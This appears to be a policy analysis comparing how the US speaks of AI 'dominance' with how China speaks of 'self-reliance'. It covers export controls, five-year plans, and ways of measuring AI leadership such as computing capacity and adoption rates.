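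The AI Action Plan recognizes that a supplier can gain power over its customers. It argues that spreading American technology would stop rivals from "making our allies dependent on foreign adversary technology". It does not call allies that buy from the United States dependent, although a government whose hospitals and ministries run on American chips and models would find it hard to switch. The plan also warns that customers will "turn to our rivals" if American companies fail to meet demand, and customers who can do that still have some bargaining power.

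The AI Action Plan openly proposes to make others comply with American export controls. It calls on allies to adopt the controls and not to "backfill", which means selling an adversary the goods that American companies may not sell. If allies backfill anyway, the plan says the United States should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. This is dominance in the full sense, since a foreign company would have to follow American rules in its trade with a third country. That power depends on what the plan calls the "near-monopolies" of the United States and its close allies over many parts of chipmaking.

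The 2025 AI Action Plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, works against dependence. The plan favors these models partly because start-ups can use them without relying on the provider of a closed model. It says open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and it wants those models to be American. But a company that releases an open model has little control over people who have already downloaded it. An American open standard would bring influence and perhaps customers for American chips, but much less leverage than a closed model would.

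Selling chips to China would enlarge the American AI ecosystem but also strengthen a rival, so the goal of having the largest ecosystem conflicts with the goal of denying adversaries computing power. The AI Action Plan gives priority to denying China that computing power.

### Dominance after the Action Plan

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan for the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research. In the order, as printed in the Federal Register, he described a "race for global technology dominance" to develop AI and compared the effort in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The tasks in the order are to share computers and scientific data among laboratories, universities and companies, and Trump also told officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, although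 the comparison might suggest a weapon that only one country possesses. The Department of Energy (2025) announced the mission in milder terms, as a way to strengthen "technological leadership and global competitiveness".

The most practical use of "dominance" in any of the orders came in December 2025, when Trump used it against state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, he repeated the policy of sustaining and enhancing "global AI dominance" but added that the means would be "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with that policy, and gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a harmful law. The Federal Register text also includes the phrase "race with adversaries for supremacy", but the order's instructions cover state laws, federal grants and disclosure rules,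 and have almost nothing to do with China.

The same month, on 4 December according to Lawfare, the administration released a general foreign policy strategy, the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). It applies "dominance" to energy, finance, the economy and the armed forces, but does not use the phrase "AI dominance". Its goal for AI is for American technology and standards to "drive the world forward". It claims that the United States "still holds the dominant position in the key technologies that the world needs", which presumably include AI, but rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States. The two positions are compatible if technological dominance means supplying the world and global domination means governing it, but they are hard to reconcile with unquestioned and unchallenged dominance.

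The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, took the language of dominance furthest. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, it quoted the policy from Executive Order 14179 and turned it into "Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). The Secretary told senior leaders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables". He described a force that adopts AI faster than its enemies, and he expected those enemies to keep adapting. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* presents AI as a means to "air and space dominance", an older military goal.

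By August 2026 the official US goal for military AI had become modest. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) lists three priority areas for "battlefield dominance". The United States is to have "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only a "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy, perhaps because a clear lead seemed too hard to keep in what the strategy calls a "rapidly evolving area". The strategy uses the phrase "global technological dominance" to describe China's ambitions.

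Other White House papers went back to the language of leadership. In its summary of Trump's record, a June 2026 fact sheet described the Action Plan as an attack on rules that hinder "America's ability to lead in this key technology". When Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence", his officials had still not settled on a word for how far ahead the country should be.

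### A useful slogan or a harmful one

Supporters can defend "dominance" as a blunt name for a sensible commercial strategy. *Winning the AI Race*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after chairing NSCAI, called the plan the administration's most consequential AI policy to date. The Wilson Center praised the plan for considering the whole ecosystem, including energy and applications as well as models. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in 2025, Kratsios presented the United States as the prospective "global partner of choice", a phrase close to one of Sullivan's. On this view, most countries will use either American or Chinese systems, and an American government would be foolish to leave that market to China. A goal as simple as dominance also makes it clear to dozens of agencies that speed matters.

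Critics can reply that the slogan makes the strategy harder to carry out. When American sales teams offer partnership while the president promises unchallenged dominance, foreign governments have another reason to build the "sovereign AI" that some were already pursuing in 2024. The word also makes success hard to judge, because the plan doesn't state how large an ecosystem must be to count as dominant or who would measure it. In Executive Order 14365, Trump also used a race with other countries to justify overriding state laws that many Americans support for reasons unrelated to China.

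Other critics accepted the administration's goals but doubted how it planned to reach them. In the Atlantic Council's *What Trump's National Security Strategy means for US foreign policy*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles argued that the administration would have to invest in research to reach the strategy's goals for technological leadership. Jorge Gastelumendi thought the strategy's goals for dominance in energy and technology needed more attention to resilience.

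Most of the plan is closer to industrial policy than to a design for controlling other countries, as its defenders argue. But it also includes a threat of tariffs against allies that ignore American export controls, which foreign buyers have good reason to take seriously.

### Winning without a finish line

The Action Plan calls itself a "roadmap to victory", and its comparison with the space race suggests an end point. It does not name one, since having the largest ecosystem is only a ranking. Trump's wish to "maintain" dominance and the Pentagon's reference to a race "for the foreseeable future" both imply that the competition will continue.

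The ecosystem argument implies some self-reinforcement. If American standards attract foreign customers and those customers enlarge the American ecosystem, the standards become harder to displace. The AI Action Plan leaves this loop implicit, and its warning that customers might turn to rivals shows that it does not treat the loop as very strong. The plan predicts that AI will speed up science but does not argue that AI will improve itself and give its first owner a lead that rivals cannot close.

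Two passages come close to claiming that AI would override a rival's other strengths. In the epigraph, Trump said that breakthroughs in AI and other technologies could "reshape the global balance of power", and in Executive Order 14365 he wrote that AI leadership would promote American "dominance across many domains". Neither says that a rival's army, economy or nuclear weapons would cease to matter. The National Security Strategy lists AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power", but it also calls a favourable balance of conventional forces essential. The science strategy of August 2026 comes nearest to denying the claim. It says of America's nuclear submarines, land-based missiles and bombers that "No single breakthrough defeats all three." China's nuclear arsenal is smaller, but the same reasoning applies to any country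 that spreads its weapons across several systems.

The Action Plan's recommendations assume that a country can catch up after falling behind, although its introduction calls the AI opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose", which could mean that a country gets only one chance. The plan calls for the United States to bring back chip manufacturing, overcome decades of stagnation in electricity supply and build the world's largest scientific datasets after falling behind in data. On the scale from competitive advantage to decisive advantage, the plan claims dominance, mainly through standards, sales and control of the chip supply. That is a higher claim than the one in the 2024 memorandum, but it still leaves a defeated rival free to catch up, as the plan asks Americans to do.

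## "Self-reliance" in Chinese policy after US export controls

While the White House was moving from "leadership" to "dominance", Chinese officials were giving more prominence to 自立自强 (*zili ziqiang*), usually translated as "self-reliance". The official headline for the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, opened with a call for it. The headline for the 2018 session had been a call for strong leadership and good planning. Between the two sessions, the US government cut Chinese companies off from the best AI chips. The new wording and its timing are not enough to show that China's leaders had given up on leading in AI and now only wanted to manage without American suppliers.

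### What the American rules restrict

The US Commerce Department issued its first broad export controls on 7 October 2022. Companies need a licence to sell China chips above a set level of computing power and data-transfer speed, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, which leading laboratories were then using to train their models. They also need a licence to supply machines and parts that a Chinese factory could use to make advanced chips, and American engineers need permission to help such a factory. The department normally refuses these licences. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Taiwanese manufacturers cannot supply the restricted chips instead.

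Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that fell below the threshold because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Commerce Department rewrote the threshold in October 2023 to cover them. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025 and later loosened some limits on chip sales to China. The controls on chipmaking machines, however, are a greater obstacle to Chinese self-reliance than the controls on chips.

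### Three terms and their history

自立自强 combines 自立, standing on one's own feet, with 自强, making oneself strong. Translators often drop the second half. CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) uses "Persist in Being Self-Reliant" in its headline, while Xinhua's own English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "self-reliance and strength". The shorter version sounds more defensive than the Chinese because self-reliance doesn't imply strength.

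自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "independent and controllable", is a narrower term, which officials use for products and supply chains that no foreign government can cut off or tamper with. CSET translates it more literally as "autonomously controllable", which in a text about AI could misleadingly suggest machines that control themselves.

卡脖子 (*ka bozi*) means to seize someone by the neck. A "stranglehold" technology is one that a foreign supplier could withhold to halt a Chinese industry. The expression spread in 2018, after the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and nearly put it out of business. The state-run *Science and Technology Daily* then published a series on 35 such technologies.

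The table shows where these terms, and two older ones, occur in three of the main texts.

| Term | 2017 Plan | April 2025 readout | 15th Five-Year Plan (2026), parts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 自立自强, "self-reliance and strength" | absent | headline and text | a main goal, and in the title of part 3 |
| 自主可控, "independent and controllable" | absent | AI hardware and software | computing hardware and software; industrial supply chains |
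| 卡脖子, "stranglehold" | absent | absent | absent |
| 制高点, "high point" | AI science and technology | absent | science and technology in general; industrial uses of AI |
| 主动, "the initiative" | competition in AI | AI development and governance | international competition in general |

The 2017 Plan uses none of the three newer terms, but it reflects the worry behind them. China's State Council admitted large gaps in high-end chips and called for breakthroughs in graphics processors, the type of chip that the US government restricted five years later. DigiChina's translators wrote "graphic processing", which hides the reference to chips. The State Council also wanted China to have its own self-driving platform, and it directed money for AI hardware and software through two state programmes from a 2006 science plan, one for high-end chips and basic software and the other for chipmaking equipment.

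The 2017 plan relied partly on foreign help to close the gaps. It promised to make it easier for AI companies to buy foreign firms and open research centres abroad, and it encouraged foreign companies to set up research centres in China. The AI passages in the plan for 2026 to 2030 still call for international cooperation but no longer mention buying foreign companies.

### How far the controls explain the wording

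Chinese leaders were already using the language of self-reliance before the US issued its October 2022 chip rules. In September 2018, on a visit to the north-east, Xi said that advanced technology was becoming harder to obtain abroad and that protectionism was forcing China onto the road of self-reliance, which he said was not a bad thing. He used Mao's older term, 自力更生 (*zili gengsheng*), roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts". A month later he told the Politburo's first session on AI that China had to control the critical technologies itself. In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee made self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national development. Xi called for faster progress towards it in his report to the Party congress that opened on 16 October 2022. The chip rules had come out nine days earlier, but his drafters had spent months preparing the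 report.

If American policy caused the change in vocabulary, the ZTE ban and the later measures against Huawei are more likely causes than the rules on AI chips. The chip rules may still explain why self-reliance became so prominent in AI policy. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new five-year plan, Paul Triolo pointed out that officials had drafted the previous plan before the controls and had treated chips and AI as part of ordinary industrial modernisation. He found the new plan much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and winning the "strategic initiative". The State Council had already used "strategic initiative" about AI in 2017, so the phrase is weak evidence of a change, but the new plan does pay more attention to bottlenecks.

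Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China linked the controls to the plan's measures for getting more work out of the chips China already has, such as a national network to send computing jobs to underused data centres and a push to move companies onto public cloud services. Chinese organisations use the cloud much less than American ones (about 28 per cent against roughly 60 per cent), so scarce chips are scattered among many small installations. The government would have less reason to care about this if Chinese companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, although Schaefer thought the measures would be useful with or without the controls.

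The controls explain less of the increase in the amount of text on AI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in its predecessor. ChatGPT appeared between the two plans, and Chinese planners would surely have written more about AI even without US chip restrictions.

### Xi's April 2025 speech

Xi's argument made self-reliance in chips a requirement for gaining an advantage in AI. He first said that China had to achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to 占领先机, 赢得优势 (get in early and win an advantage) in AI. He then called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software and for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software.

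Translations differ on how large an advantage Xi meant. CSET's version has China "win superiority", and its introduction says Xi stressed the importance of achieving it. The Chinese word is 优势 (*youshi*), which CSET translates as "advantages" earlier in the same readout, where Xi praises China's system for mobilising national resources. The newsletter Sinocism has "gain the advantage", and *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), in the state-run China Daily, uses "competitive edge" in a subheading. These milder versions are closer to the word's usual sense, and they place Xi's sentence near the bottom of the scale from competitive advantage to decisive advantage.

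Foreign analysts focused on the speech's industrial message. *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, described the speech as a call for nationwide mobilisation. The newsletter Sinocism judged it bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese AI chips. It also predicted that the two countries would keep building separate AI systems no matter how far the United States relaxed its controls. That seems a fair inference, because the United States has already restricted sales to China and could do so again.

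### Governance abroad and "AI Plus" at home

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan was written for foreign governments and says much more about sharing technology than about self-reliance. It calls for open-source development, computing infrastructure for poorer countries and a central role for the United Nations. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he listed the short supply of AI chips among the obstacles to its development. He presented the shortage to this foreign audience as a reason for open trade, although speeches to officials at home use it to justify self-reliance.

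A month later the State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions, which tell ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. The supporting measures include work on AI chips. The opinions describe the goal as a new form of intelligent economy and society based on 人机协同, 跨界融合, 共创分享 (people and machines working together, industries merging, and joint creation and sharing). The 2017 Plan describes the intelligent economy with the same twelve characters in the same order. It also called for an "application-oriented" approach, 应用导向, a phrase that reappeared in the headline of Xi's 2025 session. The emphasis on putting AI to use is therefore older than the chip controls, even if the controls made it more attractive.

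### Self-reliance in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's five-year plans begin as recommendations from the Party. The State Council turns these into a detailed outline, which the legislature approves. The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for 2026 to 2030 on 23 October 2025, and the legislature approved the outline in March 2026. Sylvia Ma reported in the South China Morning Post that the recommendations made technological self-reliance a major national goal for the first time in at least a decade.

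That goal is more ambitious than its name suggests. In the official English version of *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), the paragraph on self-reliance calls for China to keep pace or even lead the way "in many more fields". The outline evidently counts leading as one of the results of self-reliance. It uses two running terms, 并跑 (*bingpao*), to run alongside, and 领跑 (*lingpao*), to run in front, and adds that spending on research and development should grow by at least 7 per cent a year.

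They were most forceful about the weak points, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" (决定性突破) in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. "Decisive" here describes progress on a technical problem, not a settling of the rivalry with the United States. A Chinese factory could make a decisive breakthrough in chips and still trail the best foreign producer. Chorzempa pointed to another military image, "storm heavily fortified positions", and compared the plan's tone to that of the White House's Action Plan. The Chinese word, 攻坚 (*gongjian*), comes from warfare, but officials also used it for the campaign against rural poverty.

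Self-reliance also has limits in practice. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, noted that Beijing had pressed companies to use domestic hardware but had not pressed them to change how they train their models. Several leading Chinese laboratories face accusations of distilling American models on a large scale, which means training their own models on the American models' output. A government that wanted complete independence would object to this, so Chinese officials seem mainly concerned with goods that a foreign government can stop at the border.

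### The "commanding heights" of industrial application

In 2017 the State Council used 制高点, "commanding heights", only for AI technology. Its 2026 outline uses the term in two places. Part 3 calls for China to seize the commanding heights of scientific and technological development in general, while the chapter on "AI Plus" calls for it to seize the commanding heights of AI 产业应用 (*chanye yingyong*), industrial application. Where the term is applied to AI by name, it has therefore shifted from inventing the technology to using it.

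Readers of the official English could easily miss the image of "commanding heights", because the Party's translators turned the general phrase into "achieve a leading position" and the one about AI into "gain the edge in AI industrial application". Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, an unofficial translation, keeps the image with "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". The official version may be an attempt to reassure foreigners, though it also reflects how loosely officials use the term. The Chinese verb has become a little more competitive since the 2017 Plan, which has China "occupy" the high point. Later texts use 抢占 (*qiangzhan*), which means to grab it before someone else does.

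A lead in applying AI is less exclusive than a lead in the technology, because a laboratory that builds the best model can refuse to share it, while a Chinese steelworks that uses AI well does not stop a German one from doing the same. China also has a better chance of leading in application. The national strengths Xi listed in April 2025 were data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market, all of which help more with using AI than with inventing it. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Why Should the “AI Plus” Initiative Be Fully Implemented?* (2025) explained the passage to the public as a plan for integrating AI into the economy.

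An August article in the Chinese trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) explains "AI Plus" in more competitive terms. It says the global contest has shifted from the technical performance of AI to whole industrial ecosystems, and that China needs "AI Plus" to win the initiative. This is close to the White House's argument that the largest ecosystem brings the greatest benefits. The article also acknowledges that China is still catching up in some technologies and lacks enough computing power. Applying AI widely will not avoid the computing shortage, because running models for millions of users also takes a large number of chips.

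Two analyses from Washington think tanks support the idea that the emphasis really changed. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that a main theme of the plan was spreading AI through the economy rather than focusing only on frontier research. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributed Chinese developers' different direction to both constraints on the industry and government policy.

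But the planners still sought a leading position in technology. The outline lists AI first among strategic frontier technologies, before quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, and calls for faster breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core techniques. Applying AI can also help advance the technology. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT), covers the use of large models in making semiconductors and software, both of which self-reliance requires.

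### A substitute for leading, a route to it or a safeguard

The case that self-reliance has replaced the aim of leading rests mostly on omissions. The 2026 chapters on AI do not repeat the 2017 goals of reaching a "world-leading level" and becoming a main world centre of AI innovation, and the only high point they aim for is in industrial use. A government that had lost access to the best chips might well prefer goals it could reach without them.

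This silence is weak evidence, though, because the State Council has not withdrawn the 2017 Plan, whose final goals are due in 2030, the last year of the new five-year plan. The self-reliance goal itself also includes the wish to lead. Some observers even saw more confidence in the new plan than in the old one. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still worried about falling too far behind the United States.

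There is much better evidence that self-reliance is a means of getting ahead. Xi's sentence in April 2025 and the five-year plan's goal both describe it this way. This also makes practical sense, because a country that needs a rival's permission to train its best models will struggle to stay ahead of that rival.

Yet this cannot be the only purpose. If Chinese leaders cared only about having the best AI as soon as possible, they would let companies buy whatever foreign chips they could get. Pressing companies to use domestic hardware, which is generally less capable, slows AI development. This policy is easier to explain as protection against another cut-off. The outline's section on making industrial chains more "independent and controllable" supports this explanation. It includes backup production for key industries and stores of essential goods, which would be worth having even if China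 had no hope of leading in any field.

Self-reliance is therefore best understood as both a route to leadership and a protection against American pressure. The two aims can conflict in the short run, when a company has to choose between a faster foreign chip and a Chinese one with a safer supply, but they align over a decade or more. China can pursue either without believing that an AI lead would settle its rivalry with the United States. A country has the same good reasons to secure its supply of chips as its supply of oil.

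### The rejection of hegemony and monopoly

Chinese leaders have promised for half a century not to seek hegemony. Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in 1974 that China would never be a superpower, and the preamble to the Chinese constitution opposes "hegemonism". The CPC Central Committee used the word again in October 2025, warning that "hegemonism and power politics pose greater threats". The sentence concerns world affairs in general and does not mention AI or the United States, though few Chinese officials would doubt that it refers to the United States.

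The clearest statement about AI is in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023, the day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. In it, the Chinese government opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI could be an "international public good". In the 2026 outline, the State Council called for an open global AI ecosystem based on equal rights and mutual trust, and for helping developing countries build up their own AI.

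Sceptics can reply that these principles suit China well. China is the main target of the chip controls, so it would benefit most from a rule against coercive measures. Developing countries that accept Chinese help may also become customers for Chinese models and equipment. Sinocism said Xi's paragraph on public goods read like a "smart response" to the American Diffusion rule, which had offended many of the governments in its lower tiers. The German Marshall Fund's analysts expected Chinese technology to give Beijing geopolitical leverage.

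Weaker powers have usually been the ones to ask for equal treatment, and a request like that can be both self-interested and sincere. But China's leaders have not applied the principle to themselves, which is a stronger objection. In an April 2020 speech, published in *Qiushi* that November, Xi said that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter and retaliate against foreigners who tried to cut off its supplies. The 2026 outline calls for strengthening China's strong points as well as fixing its weak ones, and its section on "independent and controllable" industry calls for a greater competitive advantage in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 the Chinese government announced rare earth controls that covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the American rules cover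 foreign chips. It suspended them a month later.

Xi described this kind of dependence as a deterrent. His remark concerns supply chains in general more than AI, but the dependence still gives China some dominance over its customers. In their texts on AI, Chinese officials reject that sort of power by name, but they have never promised to give up first place.

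## How each government measures AI leadership

Neither government has settled on a single measure of AI leadership. Chinese planners have mostly set numerical targets for China itself, at first for the value of its AI industry and later for how widely people use AI. US officials have usually named areas in which the United States should outrank all other countries, such as chips, computing facilities and talent, but have seldom set numerical targets.

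| Document | What counts as being ahead | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Plan | Value of the core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 |
| 2017 Plan | Value of related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan by 2020, 5 trillion by 2025 and 10 trillion by 2030 |
| "AI Plus" opinions (2025) | Use of new smart devices and AI agents | Above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 |
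| The Commission's report (2021) | Chip technology | At least two generations ahead of China |
| 2024 memorandum | Talent and computing facilities | Most attractive country for talent; most sophisticated facilities |
| Action Plan (2025) | Size of the AI ecosystem, with standards and exports | Largest in the world; no figure |

The output targets in the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) measure the growth of China's AI industry but not its rank. China could meet all of them and still fall further behind if the American industry grew faster. The targets cover "core" and "related" industries, terms that the passage setting them does not define. Related industries were to be about seven times as large as the core in 2020 and more than twelve times as large in 2025, so the planners expected most of the value to come from outside the AI companies.

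The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) switched to measuring adoption. It gave no new output figure and called only for rapid growth in the core industries of the "intelligent economy". In CSET's translation, China is to "take the lead" by 2027 in integrating AI with six fields, from science to public administration. The Chinese adverb, 率先 (*shuaixian*), means "ahead of others", so the phrase may mean only that these six fields should integrate AI before other fields do.

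It is also unclear what the 70 per cent is a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* found no official guidance on how to measure it. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* took it to mean that AI would become a daily necessity for more than 70 per cent of people in China, as mobile payments already are. If officials counted devices instead, they could reach the target as people replaced old phones with ones that had an AI assistant, whether or not they used it.

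The Commission's aim for chips is the only one in the table that combines a number with a named rival. Huawei still depends on 5-to-7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes, according to the research group Epoch AI. Taiwanese factories have moved on to 3 and then 2 nanometres, which puts China two or three generations behind. American chip designers therefore have roughly the lead the Commission wanted, but that lead relies on factories outside the United States. Manufacturers still package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

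The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also judged the US government by its own spending on research and development. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* notes that this federal spending fell from a peak of more than 2 per cent of national income in the 1970s to 0.7 per cent in 2018.

The Biden administration ordered a study of the American AI industry's competitive advantage and suggested that it consider chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power (with the electricity it needs) and organisations big enough to develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. A country needs all of these to build AI, but they do not measure how many people use it or what they gain. The administration also ordered an analysis of the talent market "to the extent that reliable data is available", so it evidently knew that talent, one of its main measures,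 might be hard to assess.

In 2025 the White House chose a broader measure, the size of the whole AI ecosystem, but did not say whether that meant revenue, developers, customers or chips in use. A country with a vast home market could have the largest ecosystem by several of these measures while exporting very little, and its standards might then not be used abroad.

### A scorecard for late 2026

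The next table compares the two countries on five measures. Adoption and industry output each have two rows because the result depends on the counting method.

| Measure | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Best models, by perhaps nine months | Close followers | United States |
| Computing capacity | 72 per cent of AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 | About 10 per cent | United States |
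| Adoption, as a share | 54.6 per cent of working-age adults | 42.8 per cent of the population | Probably the United States |
| Adoption, in people | Fewer than China's, even if every American used AI | 602 million | China |
| Open models | Behind | Best open-weight models | China |
| Output, as AI revenue of leading developers | OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much as China's top six | About a tenth of those two companies' total | United States |
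| Output, against official targets | No target | Over 700 billion yuan in 2024; target of 400 billion for 2025 | China, if the definitions match |

The nine-month estimate comes from Parekh (2026), whose newsletter column *AI* of 29 November put the earlier lead at three to six months. He linked the change to new American restrictions on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the distillation of American models. Those restrictions came only that month, so part of the nine months may be a forecast. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that Chinese models would catch up during 2025.

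The American lead is much larger in computing capacity. The shares in the table are from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and China's share includes domestically made chips. 何 reported that the American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling equipment on four buildings from satellite images and used it to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there, and converted the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. In November 2026 they put the three working buildings at about 81,000 H100-equivalents,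 with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Comparing the biggest sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. According to Epoch AI's national shares, China has added about a seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022, which is twice the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026. But the giant sites in that survey accounted for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and China's chips are unusually scattered among small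 installations.

The national figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate would be about a third of China's total. Counting chips by location also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. These errors are too small to change who is ahead, and China will struggle to close the gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

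Adoption is harder to compare. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gave the official Chinese count of 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, which is more than the population of the United States. China Innovation Watch compared the Chinese rate of 42.8 per cent with a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in which 54.6 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI, and concluded that China was behind. But the Chinese rate is a share of the whole population, including small children and the very old, so the gap among working-age adults is presumably narrower.

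Microsoft uses one method to estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported estimates of 26.3 per cent for the United States and 15.4 per cent for China. But Microsoft relies partly on data from Windows computers, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* cautions that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the American rate had risen to 31.3 per cent, 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates led on this measure, with 70.1 per cent.

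Results for companies vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found from Census Bureau data that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* found that 78 per cent of the American firms in a survey of senior executives reported using it at about the same time. A government could therefore cite a respectable survey either to announce success or to raise the alarm.

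China leads in open models, but closed American models are better. The lead still matters to companies that want to run and modify a model themselves. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argued that open models and Chinese manufacturing reinforce each other, because cheap models make it easier to put AI into factories, logistics and robots. If that is right, American developers could fall behind in industrial use even if their models keep the best test scores.

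China Daily reported a total of 700 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) for China's AI industry and growth of more than 20 per cent a year. If that total covers the same businesses as the 2017 Plan's core industry, China beat its 2025 target at least a year early. At 20 per cent a year, the industry would also pass the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan during 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Much of the Chinese total presumably comes from other businesses, such as hardware makers.

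### What the choice of measure assumes

If the competition ends when somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI system, a lead of nine months could settle it, even if hardly anyone in the leading country used AI at work. Counting frontier models makes sense for that kind of race because all that matters is who is closest to building that system.

If the AI race has no finish line, a nine-month lag matters much less. A steel company that gets a model nine months late but uses it in all its mills will gain more than a competitor that uses the newest model in one office. These gains build up over years, so it makes more sense to measure leadership by the number of users, and better still by what they produce. China's "AI Plus" opinions fit this view, with adoption targets that lead up to an "intelligent economy" in 2035.

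Computing capacity matters in both kinds of contest. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treated it as the means of building the most advanced systems. It said that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and that a comparable effort might take millions by 2030. RAND also stressed the American advantage in computing power, but expected it to help transform the economy as well as secure technological leadership. Companies need chips both to train models and to run them for customers, so the same 72 per cent can support either argument.

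The Action Plan's provisions on standards and exports imply another theory, that a country gains power when others depend on its products. By that reasoning, even an excellent American model adds little to American power if only Americans use it.

A government may choose a measure because it expects to do well on it. China might choose adoption for this reason, and the United States might choose chips. The official measures are therefore imperfect evidence of what either government believes about the competition.

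### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the best-known argument for counting adoption. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. Their benefits arrive slowly because companies first have to reorganise their work around them. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology most widely, even if someone else invented it. Ding was disputing the common view that a country rises by inventing new technologies and dominating the industries that make them. He thought spreading a technology depended less on a few brilliant scientists than on a broad supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt it to each trade.

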